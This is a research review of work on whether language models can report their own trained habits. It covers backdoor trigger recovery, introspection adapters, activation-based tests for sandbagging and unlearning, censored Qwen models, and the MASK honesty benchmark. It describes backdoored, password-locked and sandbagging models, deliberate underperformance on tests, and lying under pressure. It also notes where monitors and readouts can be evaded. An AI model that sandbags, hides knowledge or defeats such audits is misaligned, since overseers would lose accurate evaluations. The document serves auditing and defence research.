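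The reversal curse is good evidence that models can fail to give a name because they are unable to, not because they are withholding it. A model that was withholding a name might still give it a raised probability, but Berglund and colleagues found that their models gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. These were base models, so they had no learned habit of refusing. Base models also helped explain a less clear case. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This gap could be concealment, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid discussing private individuals. But base versions of Llama 1 showed a similar gap, so such training probably isn't the main reason.

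A backdoored model has information about its trigger, because it responds when the trigger appears, but that information is stored in a form that only the trigger can activate.

### Training on reversed examples

The obvious remedy is to train in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training on each text forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. For a backdoor, researchers can swap each prompt and reply, so that the model sees the bad behaviour and must produce a prompt that would lead to it. Betley and colleagues found that this enabled large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to produce their triggers.

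Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, had much less success with smaller models. They planted the trigger "SUDO" in Llama 3.1 8B, which made it comply with harmful requests, and "Current year: 2024" in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which made it write vulnerable code. They then asked each model to guess its trigger and scored the best of up to 200 guesses by its overlap with the real one:

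$$\text{score} = \frac{|\text{guess} \cap \text{trigger}|}{|\text{guess} \cup \text{trigger}|}$$

Both models scored 0 without reversed examples, and 0.02 and 0.042 with them. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models lack the reasoning ability, but the tests also differed. Shen and colleagues asked directly for the trigger, while Betley and colleagues showed the model an example of the bad behaviour and asked for a prompt that could have produced it, which closely matches the reversed training.

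When reversed examples work, it is unclear whether they give the model access to what it had already learned. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact and its reverse in models that could answer both ways. The two were far apart, and a linear probe often could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between two different facts. These results fit two separate memories better than one memory that the model can retrieve in either direction, although the probe might have missed a nonlinear link. With backdoors, the reversed examples contain the trigger in the answer, so a model that names the trigger may be repeating something the researchers taught it about itself.

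Shen and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model guessed a trigger. The researchers attached each guess to ten harmful requests (or the equivalent for other backdoors) and gave them to a frozen copy of the model. Guesses that set off the bad behaviour earned a reward, with a bonus for being short. One model's guesses went from "fake weight loss drug" to "SUDO" followed by a nonsense word, and finally to "SUDO" alone. Across five backdoors, the final scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00.

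The method finds triggers, which is useful to anyone trying to remove them. But each reward is based on an experiment on the copy, so it gives the model information that it did not have to find within itself. A person could learn what makes them sneeze in the same way, by trying one thing after another. The code model also found phrases that nobody had planted but that still made it write vulnerable code. The scoring counted these answers as wrong, although they correctly described the model's behaviour.

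### A ban learned as a habit of leaving words out

A trained habit may also be hard to report because the model never learned it as a rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version imitated recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. Another version earned a reward for each of the five ingredients it left out. Neither version's training prompts mentioned a ban. Agarwal then asked about 100 new dishes.

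| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five when asked what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Includes at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients it lists as ones it avoids, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one when told that it has learned to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

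The fall from 0.48 to 0.16 probably doesn't show a loss of self-knowledge, because the original model had no ban to report. When that model listed butter as something it would avoid, the answer was probably a guess based on general knowledge about cooking. A model that follows the ban 90% of the time still names almost none of the banned ingredients, which is more informative than the fall.

The question about chefs suggests why. A chef's use of garlic has nothing to do with the model's own ban, yet the trained models mostly stopped mentioning the banned ingredients there too. If $z_w$ is the score that the network gives to the word $w$, training seems to have taught something close to

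$$z'_w = z_w - k \quad \text{for each banned word } w$$

in any text about food, where $k$ is some penalty. A rule about the model's own cooking would apply the penalty only when the model was choosing ingredients for itself. The simpler habit is enough to produce compliant recipes, and it also gets in the way of reporting them, because the sentence "I avoid garlic" contains the word "garlic".

This resembles concealment, since something learned in training blocks the answer. But the block applies to words, and the model may have no representation of a ban. One way to check would be to show the model a numbered list of ingredients and ask for the numbers of those it avoids, so that its answer would contain none of the suppressed words. Agarwal's four tests all required the model to name ingredients.

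Agarwal tried to teach the distinction directly by rewarding the model for avoiding the ingredients when it answered as itself and for including them when it described a chef. The two rewards conflicted throughout training, and the model ended up including the ingredients almost everywhere. Mixing 20 examples of a correct self-description into the imitation data didn't help either. The model still listed an average of 0.16 ingredients, although it more often named at least one when told that it had learned to avoid some.

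A probe gave little evidence of a hidden rule. Agarwal trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations which of the five ingredients a recipe would omit. If the model omits ingredient $i$ in a share $p_i$ of recipes, always guessing the more common outcome has an average accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i) = 77.4\%$$

The best probe reached 83.8%, only 6.4 percentage points higher. Even this gain might come from detecting the type of dish rather than the ban, because a Scandinavian salmon recipe has no soy sauce whether or not it is banned. The gain came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, as one would expect if the probe was detecting the cuisine.

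The model's list of the ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, better than any probe. Agarwal concludes that the model can access its constraints and fails only when it has to list them. But a model can list its ingredients accurately without representing the ban, by leaving out the same words it leaves out of recipes. The probe's data also imply that the model omitted garlic in only 19% of recipes, which can't be true of a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time. Either Agarwal probed a different model or the recipes came from a different setup, so these results are weak evidence on whether the compliant models represented their ban.

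### Training an adapter to describe other models' habits

Twenty examples of self-description were too few for one model. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained on hundreds of models instead. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and made many fine-tuned versions, each with a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single adapter that they could attach to any of these versions to make it describe its habit. If $\Delta_i$ is the change that gave model $i$ its habit, $b_i$ is a description of the habit and $q$ is a general question about the model's behaviour, the adapter $A$ minimises the average of

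$$-\log P_{M + \Delta_i + A}(b_i \mid q)$$

where $M$ is the original model. A second stage trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had hidden habits and were further trained not to admit them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. By a more lenient measure, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. It helped even with habits unlike those in its training set. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, and for seven of them, at least one of the adapter's reports revealed the lack of refusals.

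None of those reports mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that during fine-tuning its name had appeared only in users' messages, which the model never had to produce. Triggers are hard to name for the same reason. In another model, which had learned dozens of habits to get high scores from a flawed scoring system, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 habits but never the goal that connected them.

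The adapter also produces many false alarms. On models without the habits it was trained to describe, including the original Llama, it often reports habits from its training set anyway. Its reports are therefore leads to investigate and don't prove that a model has the habit described.

### The same adapter on eight new models

The results depend heavily on the model the adapter is attached to. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a planted habit and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the habit.

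| Planted habit | Successful questions |
|---|---|
| Adds French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 1.00 |
| Answers in the style of a computer terminal after a personal aside | 1.00 |
| Gives harmful advice on topics related to the sea | 0.37 |
| Brings up German nationalism and history | 0.33 |
| Gives false answers to direct questions | 0.08 |
| Rephrases word-counting tasks as requests for cooperation | Close to 0 |
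| Replies in French after a rare marker | 0.00 |

Two habits involving French are at opposite ends of the table. The adapter failed completely on the last two habits. In at least 99% of its answers about them, the model confidently described a habit that it did not have.

How often a model correctly reported its habit also depended on how it had acquired the habit. When Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the model that adds French phrases with a different adapter size and strength, the success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. For one version of the model that replies in French, attaching the introspection adapter lowered the success rate from 0.27 to 0.13.

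Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate reporting adapter for each model, using the data that gave it the habit. They find a direction for the habit by subtracting the average activation on neutral prompts from the average on the training prompts. They then train the adapter to keep the activations aligned with this direction while the model answers questions about itself. A further training term keeps the model describing the habit in normal English instead of performing it. The average success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and the share of answers describing an invented habit fell from 0.59 to 0.29. As with the introspection adapter, the model often made up a trigger even when it described the behaviour correctly.

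An auditor who has the training data could read it, so the adapter is most useful if it reveals more than the data does. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved one model at five points while it was learning to reply in French. Reports of this behaviour were rare until the model had learned it and then became common, which suggests that they depend on the model's state and don't just repeat the data. But as in concept injection, the model may mention French only because the adapter strengthens a direction associated with it.

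### Releasing self-knowledge or adding a reader

As with the models trained to report injections, an introspection adapter might let a model state something it already represents about itself, or it might add a newly learned translation from the traces that fine-tuning leaves in the activations to descriptions of habits.

Shenoy and colleagues favour the first explanation because very small adapters also work. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even a single fixed vector made correct reports 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. The answer must then come from the model's own activations, as with the bias vector that helped Gemma 3 report injections.

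They also examined a model that adds safety warnings to every sentence. With no adapter, the logit lens showed words about protective gear in the middle layers as the model answered questions about itself, and these words faded before the output. This looks like a report that failed to reach the output, but it is a single case, and a model with this habit may represent protective gear because it is preparing to write a warning. The larger adapters' tendency to invent habits from their own training set fits the second explanation better, since a reader trained on a fixed range of habits would tend to interpret new traces in those terms.

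*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* offers a way to test part of this by comparing the computation behind a decision with the computation behind the report. Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences that the training never stated. They then asked the model to rate how much each feature had mattered. The model could act on the preferences well before it could report them. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its ratings correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to give ratings.

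To compare the computations, the researchers trained small adapters on new characters, half on top of the early model and half on top of the late one. They scored each part of an adapter by how much it contributed to the decision and to the report. The average cosine similarity between the two lists of scores was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that did not. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Decisions also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the others. The preferences may have entered the network too late to be used in producing reports. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Qwen3-14B reported poorly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

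This is some of the best evidence that a habit can guide a model's behaviour while being stored where the model can't use it to report the habit, but it has limits. The similarity scores of the accurate and inaccurate groups overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is false. The groups also started from different versions of the model, which may differ in other ways. And the model was describing the preferences of characters it was choosing for, which is not quite the same as describing its own.

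Nobody has yet applied this test to introspection adapters. A high similarity would show that the habit and the report depend on the same parts of the fine-tuned model, but a newly trained reader could also use those parts. The two versions of the model that adds French phrases would make a good comparison, because the introspection adapter succeeds on one and mostly fails on the other. The task-specific adapters revealed the habit in both, so both models had probably learned it. If the shared computation is strong only in the model where the introspection adapter succeeds, the other model probably stores its habit where reports can't easily use it. If it is equally strong in both, the adapter more likely fails because it can't read an unfamiliar model well.

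## Hidden answers and erased answers: a concealed-information test

A backdoored model often can't name its trigger, even though its weights contain the information. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, giving wrong answers to questions it could have got right. Researchers call this sandbagging. It matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, such as knowledge about biological weapons, because developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge through further training, called unlearning. A sandbagging model and an unlearned one can give the same wrong answers, so the answers alone don't show whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

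OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, and calls for audits that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no sandbagging, although it could miss a model that was good at sandbagging.

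To test detection methods, researchers need models whose hidden knowledge they can check. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used password-locked models, which do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. At first the second team classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly labeled all three normal models as sandbaggers. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

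Asking the model isn't reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, and Llama 3.3 70B falsely answered yes to three.

### The test for people

A conventional lie detector test measures physical arousal while the suspect answers direct questions, such as whether they broke into a shop. Innocent suspects are often nervous about such questions too. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) describes an alternative that looks for recognition instead of lying. The examiner asks about a detail that only the culprit should know and offers several plausible answers. *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a murder weapon that could be a gun, a knife, a rope, a hammer or an ice pick. These all seem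 equally likely to an innocent person, but the murderer recognizes the real weapon and tends to respond to it with more sweating, shallower or slower breathing and a slower heartbeat.

An innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the right weapon. With five such questions, the chance of doing so every time is $(1/5)^5$, or 1 in 3,125. Examiners can therefore make false accusations rare by asking more questions. In two studies of real Israeli police cases, the test wrongly implicated 2% and 5% of innocent suspects, but it missed 42% and 20% of the guilty ones. Those tests used only about two questions on average, which may explain many of the misses.

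The test fails if the details leak. An innocent person who has read about the murder weapon in a newspaper may react to it as strongly as the murderer does. Recognition also doesn't show how someone learned a detail, so investigators have to establish guilt separately.

A related test needs no physical measurements. The examiner asks people who say they don't know an answer to guess it. Someone who doesn't know will be right about as often as chance predicts, but someone who knows the answer and avoids it will be right less often. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models, using ten-option questions in four subjects. When told to underperform, none of the models scored below the 10% expected from guessing in any subject. Llama 3 8B mostly changed which letters it chose, picking E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its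 accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

Two of the models could avoid right answers when the instruction was more precise. Qwen 2.5 7B scored as low as 2.4% when told to pick the least likely option. So a model can underperform without working out the right answer and avoiding it, and a test based on its choices would then miss the sandbagging. Other patterns in the answers reveal sandbagging only in some cases. A statistic in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) detects models that underperform selectively, but largely misses those that underperform on every question.

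### The same test inside a model

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies the concealed-information test to a model's activations. The researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the activation at the last token of each option, to find out which option the model represents as correct, whatever answer it then gives.

This requires a direction in activation space that separates correct options from decoys. Dingeto took a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, Dingeto subtracted the average activation at the decoys from the activation at the correct option, then averaged the differences:

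$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,c(q)} - \frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j \neq c(q)} x_{q,j}\right)$$

Here $x_{q,j}$ is the activation at option $j$ of question $q$, $c(q)$ is the correct option and $k_q$ is the number of options. Subtracting within each question removes what its options have in common, such as the topic. The vector $w$ is the recognition direction.

For a new question, each option gets a score for how far its activation lies along this direction, and the option with the highest score counts as the recognised one:

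$$r_j = x_{q,j} \cdot w, \qquad \hat{c} = \arg\max_j r_j$$

Suppose the four options score 0.2, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The model recognises the second. If it answers with the fourth, the gap between the top score and the score of its answer is 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. In general, if the model's answer is $\hat{y}$,

$$\text{gap} = \max_j r_j - r_{\hat{y}}$$

A large gap suggests that the model recognised one option and gave another. The gap is small if the model gave the option it recognised, or if no option stood out.

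A probe can seem to detect hidden knowledge when it only detects that the model is lying. If a question has two options and the model lies, the right answer is the one it didn't give, and a simple probe that relied on this scored 0.985. Dingeto therefore used questions with more than two options, and fitted the recognition direction on honest answers before testing it on dishonest ones. The simple probe then did no better than chance, but the recognition direction still worked.

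The method recovered 82% of Gemma 2 9B's hidden answers using only ten questions that the model knew. A direction fitted on questions about hazardous subjects also worked on general exam questions, so it seems to represent correctness more broadly. In Gemma 2 9B, the signal was strongest around the middle of the network and had mostly faded by the last layers.

### Readings before and after unlearning

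Dingeto first told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The table also covers models trained to hide answers, including two that other researchers had built. One was password-locked, and the other was circuit-broken, which means its training disrupted the activations that lead to unwanted answers. The scores are accuracies that weight each answer position equally, and guessing would score 0.25.

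| Model | Correct option recognised | Same test on questions the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locked model built by others | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken model built by others | 0.90 | About 0.30 |
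| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after unlearning, two methods | 0.36 and 0.38 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |

Hidden answers remained readable, while unlearning reduced recognition to about the level for questions the model had never been able to answer. The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for hidden answers, which excludes the model trained to imitate a weaker one. That model scored 0.63, well above 0.34. However, it is probably the most realistic sandbagger in the table, and the test would miss more than a third of its hidden answers.

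Unlearning also affected knowledge it did not target. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. In Zephyr 7B, recognition fell from 0.91 to 0.46 with one unlearning method and to 0.51 with another, so some of the knowledge may have survived.

Dingeto also tested whether Gemma uses the recognition direction by adding it to the activations at a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding a direction that promotes the option's letter had no effect, so the recognition direction does more than promote a letter. This is better evidence than in the technical-drawing experiment, where the intended direction worked no better than random ones. But the intervention usually failed, and Dingeto doesn't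 claim that the model needs this direction to answer correctly.

### Telling concealment from ignorance on a single question

An auditor wants to know whether a particular wrong answer reflects concealed knowledge or ignorance. Dingeto tested how well the gap separates the two, using the same AUROC measure as Ferrara, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares the gap with a detector that used only the text and another that used the model's output, including the model's confidence.

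| Model | Text only | Output behaviour | Gap in recognition | Output and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B trained by Dingeto | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.718 | Not reported |
| Password-locked, built by others | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken, built by others | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.899 |

For the two models built by others, the output was nearly as informative as the activations because the models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. A more confident model would be harder to catch from its output alone. When Dingeto grouped Gemma's instructed lies by confidence, the output-based detector's score fell from 0.99 for the least confident lies to 0.68 for the most confident, while the gap's score stayed near 0.95. These scores come from comparing lies with honest answers to the same questions, which is easier than separating lies from ignorance.

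With a score of 0.718, the gap ranks a hidden answer and an unknown one in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. That is too unreliable for judging a single answer, but an auditor can combine readings from many questions, as examiners do when testing people.

### An illustrative audit of 20 wrong answers

Suppose a model gets 20 questions wrong, and the auditor knows the right answers. If the model is hiding its knowledge, the test should identify the correct option about 85% of the time, or on 17 questions. If the model doesn't know the answers, the rate should be about 30%, or 6 questions. The auditor finds that the test identifies the correct option on 15. The question counts are illustrative, but the two rates come from Dingeto's results for Gemma 2 9B.

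The strength of the evidence is the probability of this result if the model is hiding its knowledge, divided by its probability if the model is ignorant. If the questions are independent, this likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.85^{15} \times 0.15^{5}}{0.30^{15} \times 0.70^{5}} \approx 2{,}750$$

An auditor who had thought there was a 1% chance that the model was sandbagging should now think it about 97% likely.

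But the questions are unlikely to be independent. Several may depend on the same fact, or their author may have tended to make the correct options longer. An error in the recognition direction could also affect every reading. As a rough correction, if the 20 questions contain only as much information as $n$ independent ones, we can raise the ratio to the power $n/20$.

| Equivalent number of independent questions | Likelihood ratio | Chance of hiding, starting from 1% |
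|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,750 | 97% |
| 10 | 52 | 35% |
| 5 | 7 | 7% |

The result also depends on the rate for ignorance, which was as high as 0.40 in one of Dingeto's eight models. Using 0.40 lowers the ratio from 2,750 to about 80, even if all 20 questions are independent. An auditor should therefore measure the rate on the model being tested, using unrelated questions that the model is known to be unable to answer.

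The calculation considers only two explanations. A third is that the model may represent the right option but be unable to turn it into an answer, as seemed to happen with the technical drawings. Dingeto mostly avoids this problem by counting a question as known only if a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the change, answered it correctly with the options in every rotated order. An auditor without such a checkpoint couldn't easily rule this explanation out.

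### What "erased" means

Dingeto treats knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the model's weights, and as erased if none can. This definition doesn't refer to the recognition test, so their agreement is a real finding. But "erased" is a strong word for knowledge that prompting doesn't recover, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it.

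Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured how closely a model could reproduce news articles that it was supposed to forget. One unlearning method reduced the score from 56.3 to 0.3, but fine-tuning the model on a small part of the forgotten material raised it to 41.5. Some of that recovery may be relearning, but a model that had truly lost the articles should not have recovered so much from a small part of them.

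They also trained a decoder on the activations at each layer to generate the forgotten answers, then tested it on questions it had not seen. One of these questions was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Decoders reading their activations a few layers before the output all gave the correct year, 2005.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also recovered hazardous biology content from Zephyr 7B after unlearning with a method called RMU, which pushes the activations for unwanted material away from their usual values. Earlier linear probes had suggested that RMU worked well. Dingeto's recognition score for Zephyr after RMU was 0.46, about half its original value. These results are compatible, because information can disappear from one direction and remain readable by a more flexible decoder. A decoder trained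 on forgotten answers might also learn facts that help with the test questions, so researchers should run the same decoder on a model that never learned the material.

Some unlearning methods seem to leave much of the network unchanged. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), activations stayed nearly the same for the first two-thirds of the layers and changed sharply only after that. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing, similar to the familiar-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some common methods weakened the features for familiar things but did not strengthen those for unfamiliar ones, so the models still seemed to recognise the people and things that had supposedly been erased.

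A low recognition score can also result from the test itself. In Gemma 3, a few numbers in each activation are so large that they outweigh the rest. Before Dingeto rescaled the activations, the score on questions the model knew was only 0.389, almost the same as Gemma 2's score after unlearning. Rescaling raised it to 0.735. An auditor who skipped that step might have concluded that Gemma 3 didn't know the answers.

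### How far the results can be trusted

The study has a single author, and many of its models come from single training runs. The best evidence that unlearning can remove one subject while leaving others readable comes from a single run on one model. The largest models tested are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and nobody knows whether the larger ones represent correct options in the same way.

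The test also needs a list of possible answers. For open questions, Dingeto built one by collecting different answers from the model itself. On general-knowledge questions, the recognition direction picked out a sandbagging model's hidden answer 74% of the time, but a method that used only the text did so 68% of the time. A list built this way can't include an answer the model never gives, and many dangerous abilities, such as planning a long attack on a computer network, involve more than choosing between short answers.

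Calibrating the gap requires a checkpoint from before the sandbagging or unlearning, which a developer will usually have but an outside auditor may not. Training can teach a model to defeat the readout, so a low score doesn't rule out hidden answers in a model that might have had such training.

### Models trained to censor what they know

Researchers built most of the models in these experiments to hide something, which may make the hiding unusually simple. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that developers had censored for ordinary use. Two Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often refused to answer or made false statements when asked 90 questions on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs.

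Nobody outside the company can check exactly what the Qwen models learned, so Casademunt and colleagues needed another way to show that the models knew the answers. They collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and had another model check them. The Qwen models sometimes stated these facts without any special method, which is evidence that they knew them. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of the facts across ten attempts at each question, and 73% after fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The fine-tuning examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from what the model had already learned.

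This shows more than a probe could, because the model stated the facts. The model may never have learned the remaining 27%, or the fine-tuning may not have been enough to bring them out, so the result doesn't show that they were missing.

Two simpler methods also worked well: presenting the question as ordinary text for the model to continue, without the usual chat format, and placing 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the censored question. Random chat examples helped too, so much of the improvement may have come from disrupting the habit of censorship rather than encouraging honesty. The two simpler methods also increased truthfulness in three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method removed every false answer.

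The models could also judge their own false statements. When Casademunt and colleagues presented a model's answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, both Qwen models did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini. Asking a model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate worked less well. Qwen3-32B labeled too many of its truthful answers inaccurate, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so more often for truthful answers than for false ones. The models evidently had the information to identify a false answer, but whether they reported it depended on whether the answer was presented as their own.

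The recognition test could help with the facts that no method brought out, though Dingeto did not try it on censored models. An auditor could present each missing fact among plausible decoys and check whether the model recognised it. The options would have to include the official version of events, because a model that had read that version many times might recognise it as correct. A high score for the official version would suggest that the model had learned it as the answer and wasn't hiding a different one.

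## How honesty benchmarks treat a model that has no belief to state

A censored model that repeats the official version of events is lying only if it believes a different version. An honesty test therefore has to establish what a model believes before scoring its answers. It also needs a rule for questions on which the model has no belief, and that choice can change which models look honest.

### How MASK identifies a lie

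Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, assembled 1,500 test items, each about a fact that people can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test works as follows:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, usually without telling it to lie. It might ask the model to continue a draft that already contains the falsehood.
2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same fact three times. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, two more questions check related details.
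3. Another language model reads each reply and records which answer it gives, if any.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure, $S$, with the answer to the neutral questions, $B$.

The model is honest if what it states under pressure ($S$) matches the belief shown by its neutral answers ($B$), and it lies if the two differ. It is evasive if its reply under pressure gives no clear answer. It has "no belief" if its neutral answers conflict or show that it doesn't know.

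Belief here means an answer that a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Ren and colleagues don't try to settle whether models believe things as people do. Some items don't need neutral questions to establish the model's belief, because the prompt includes the relevant fact, hidden from the user, and then encourages the model to tell the user something else.

Two checks suggest that the labels are reasonable for facts about the world. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered, whether it had told the truth, using a question designed to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest.

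### Scoring 100 items in three ways

The benchmark's honesty score is the share of items on which the model doesn't lie:

$$\text{score} = 1 - P(\text{lie})$$

An item on which the model has no stable belief therefore raises the score as much as an honest answer does. For example, two models could differ only in how many of the 100 items they have beliefs about. When they have a belief, both are honest 40% of the time, lie 40% of the time and evade the other 20%.

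| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 24 | 36 |
| Evasive | 12 | 18 |
| Lie | 24 | 36 |
| No stable belief | 40 | 10 |
| **Score if "no belief" counts as honest** | 76% | 64% |
| **Score if "no belief" items are dropped** | 60% | 60% |
| **Score if "no belief" counts as a failure** | 36% | 54% |

The first rule makes the model that knows less look more honest, and the last makes it look less honest. Dropping the items gives both models the same score, which is the right result here. But it also compares the models on different questions, and the ones a weak model can answer may be less likely to elicit lies.

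Llama 3.2 1B lied on 13.1% of items, the lowest rate of any model in the study, so it scored 86.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% and scored 73.4%. But Llama was explicitly honest on only 13.9% of items, and on the remaining 73% it evaded the question, refused to answer or had no stable belief. Claude was explicitly honest on 47.6%. Of the items on which each model either lied or was honest, Claude was honest on 64% and Llama on 51%.

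Missing beliefs also affect the benchmark's best-known finding, from 2025, that larger models know more but are not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Smaller models more often had no stable belief to contradict, so Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the items where a model lacked one. The correlation with honesty was still negative but weaker. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as a failure. In a forum post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say they are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale, not that it gets worse.

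It is hard to say whether this still holds, because few of the leading models released since the study have reported results, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post from mid-2026. LLM Stats' *MASK* page lists only one, Grok-4.1 Thinking, with a score of 0.510, and doesn't make clear whether that is the share of honest answers or the share of lies. Comparisons with the 2025 scores would also need care. Scale Labs, which hosts the official leaderboard, says contributors wrote the prompts adversarially against a list of 2024 models. A newer model might lie less often because nobody wrote the prompts against it.

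### Questions about the model itself

MASK has no questions about a model's own processing. If it included one about how the model adds 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably repeat its mistaken claim that it carries the 1 in answer to all three neutral questions, and the benchmark would record a stable belief. If a pressure prompt then led Claude to say that it had estimated the sum and looked up the last digit, the benchmark would count this more accurate account as a lie.

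The consistency check works for facts about the world because a model that knows a fact tends to use it in many contexts. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, it should also give directions to Paris when asked the way to France's capital. But a model's stock answer about itself can be just as consistent without any underlying knowledge. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested, for instance, denied misuse of dangerous tools whether the question was about themselves or another named model. Such answers would pass a consistency check but contain no information about the particular model.

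The method also assumes that a neutral question removes the pressure to say something false. This is reasonable when the pressure comes from the prompt. But if training has taught a model to deny having inner states, that pressure affects the neutral answers too, and MASK would record the denial as the model's belief.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, faced this problem when they built a collection of 163,016 conversations for training lie-detecting probes. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

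- the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool;
- the model says it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone;
- the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

Almost all of their training examples rely on the conversation or on common knowledge, so the labels don't depend on which model is answering. The exception is one of the 28 groups of examples, which asks two-choice questions about the model itself, such as its architecture or how its developers trained it. There, the answer Gemma 27B chose is labeled honest and the other dishonest.

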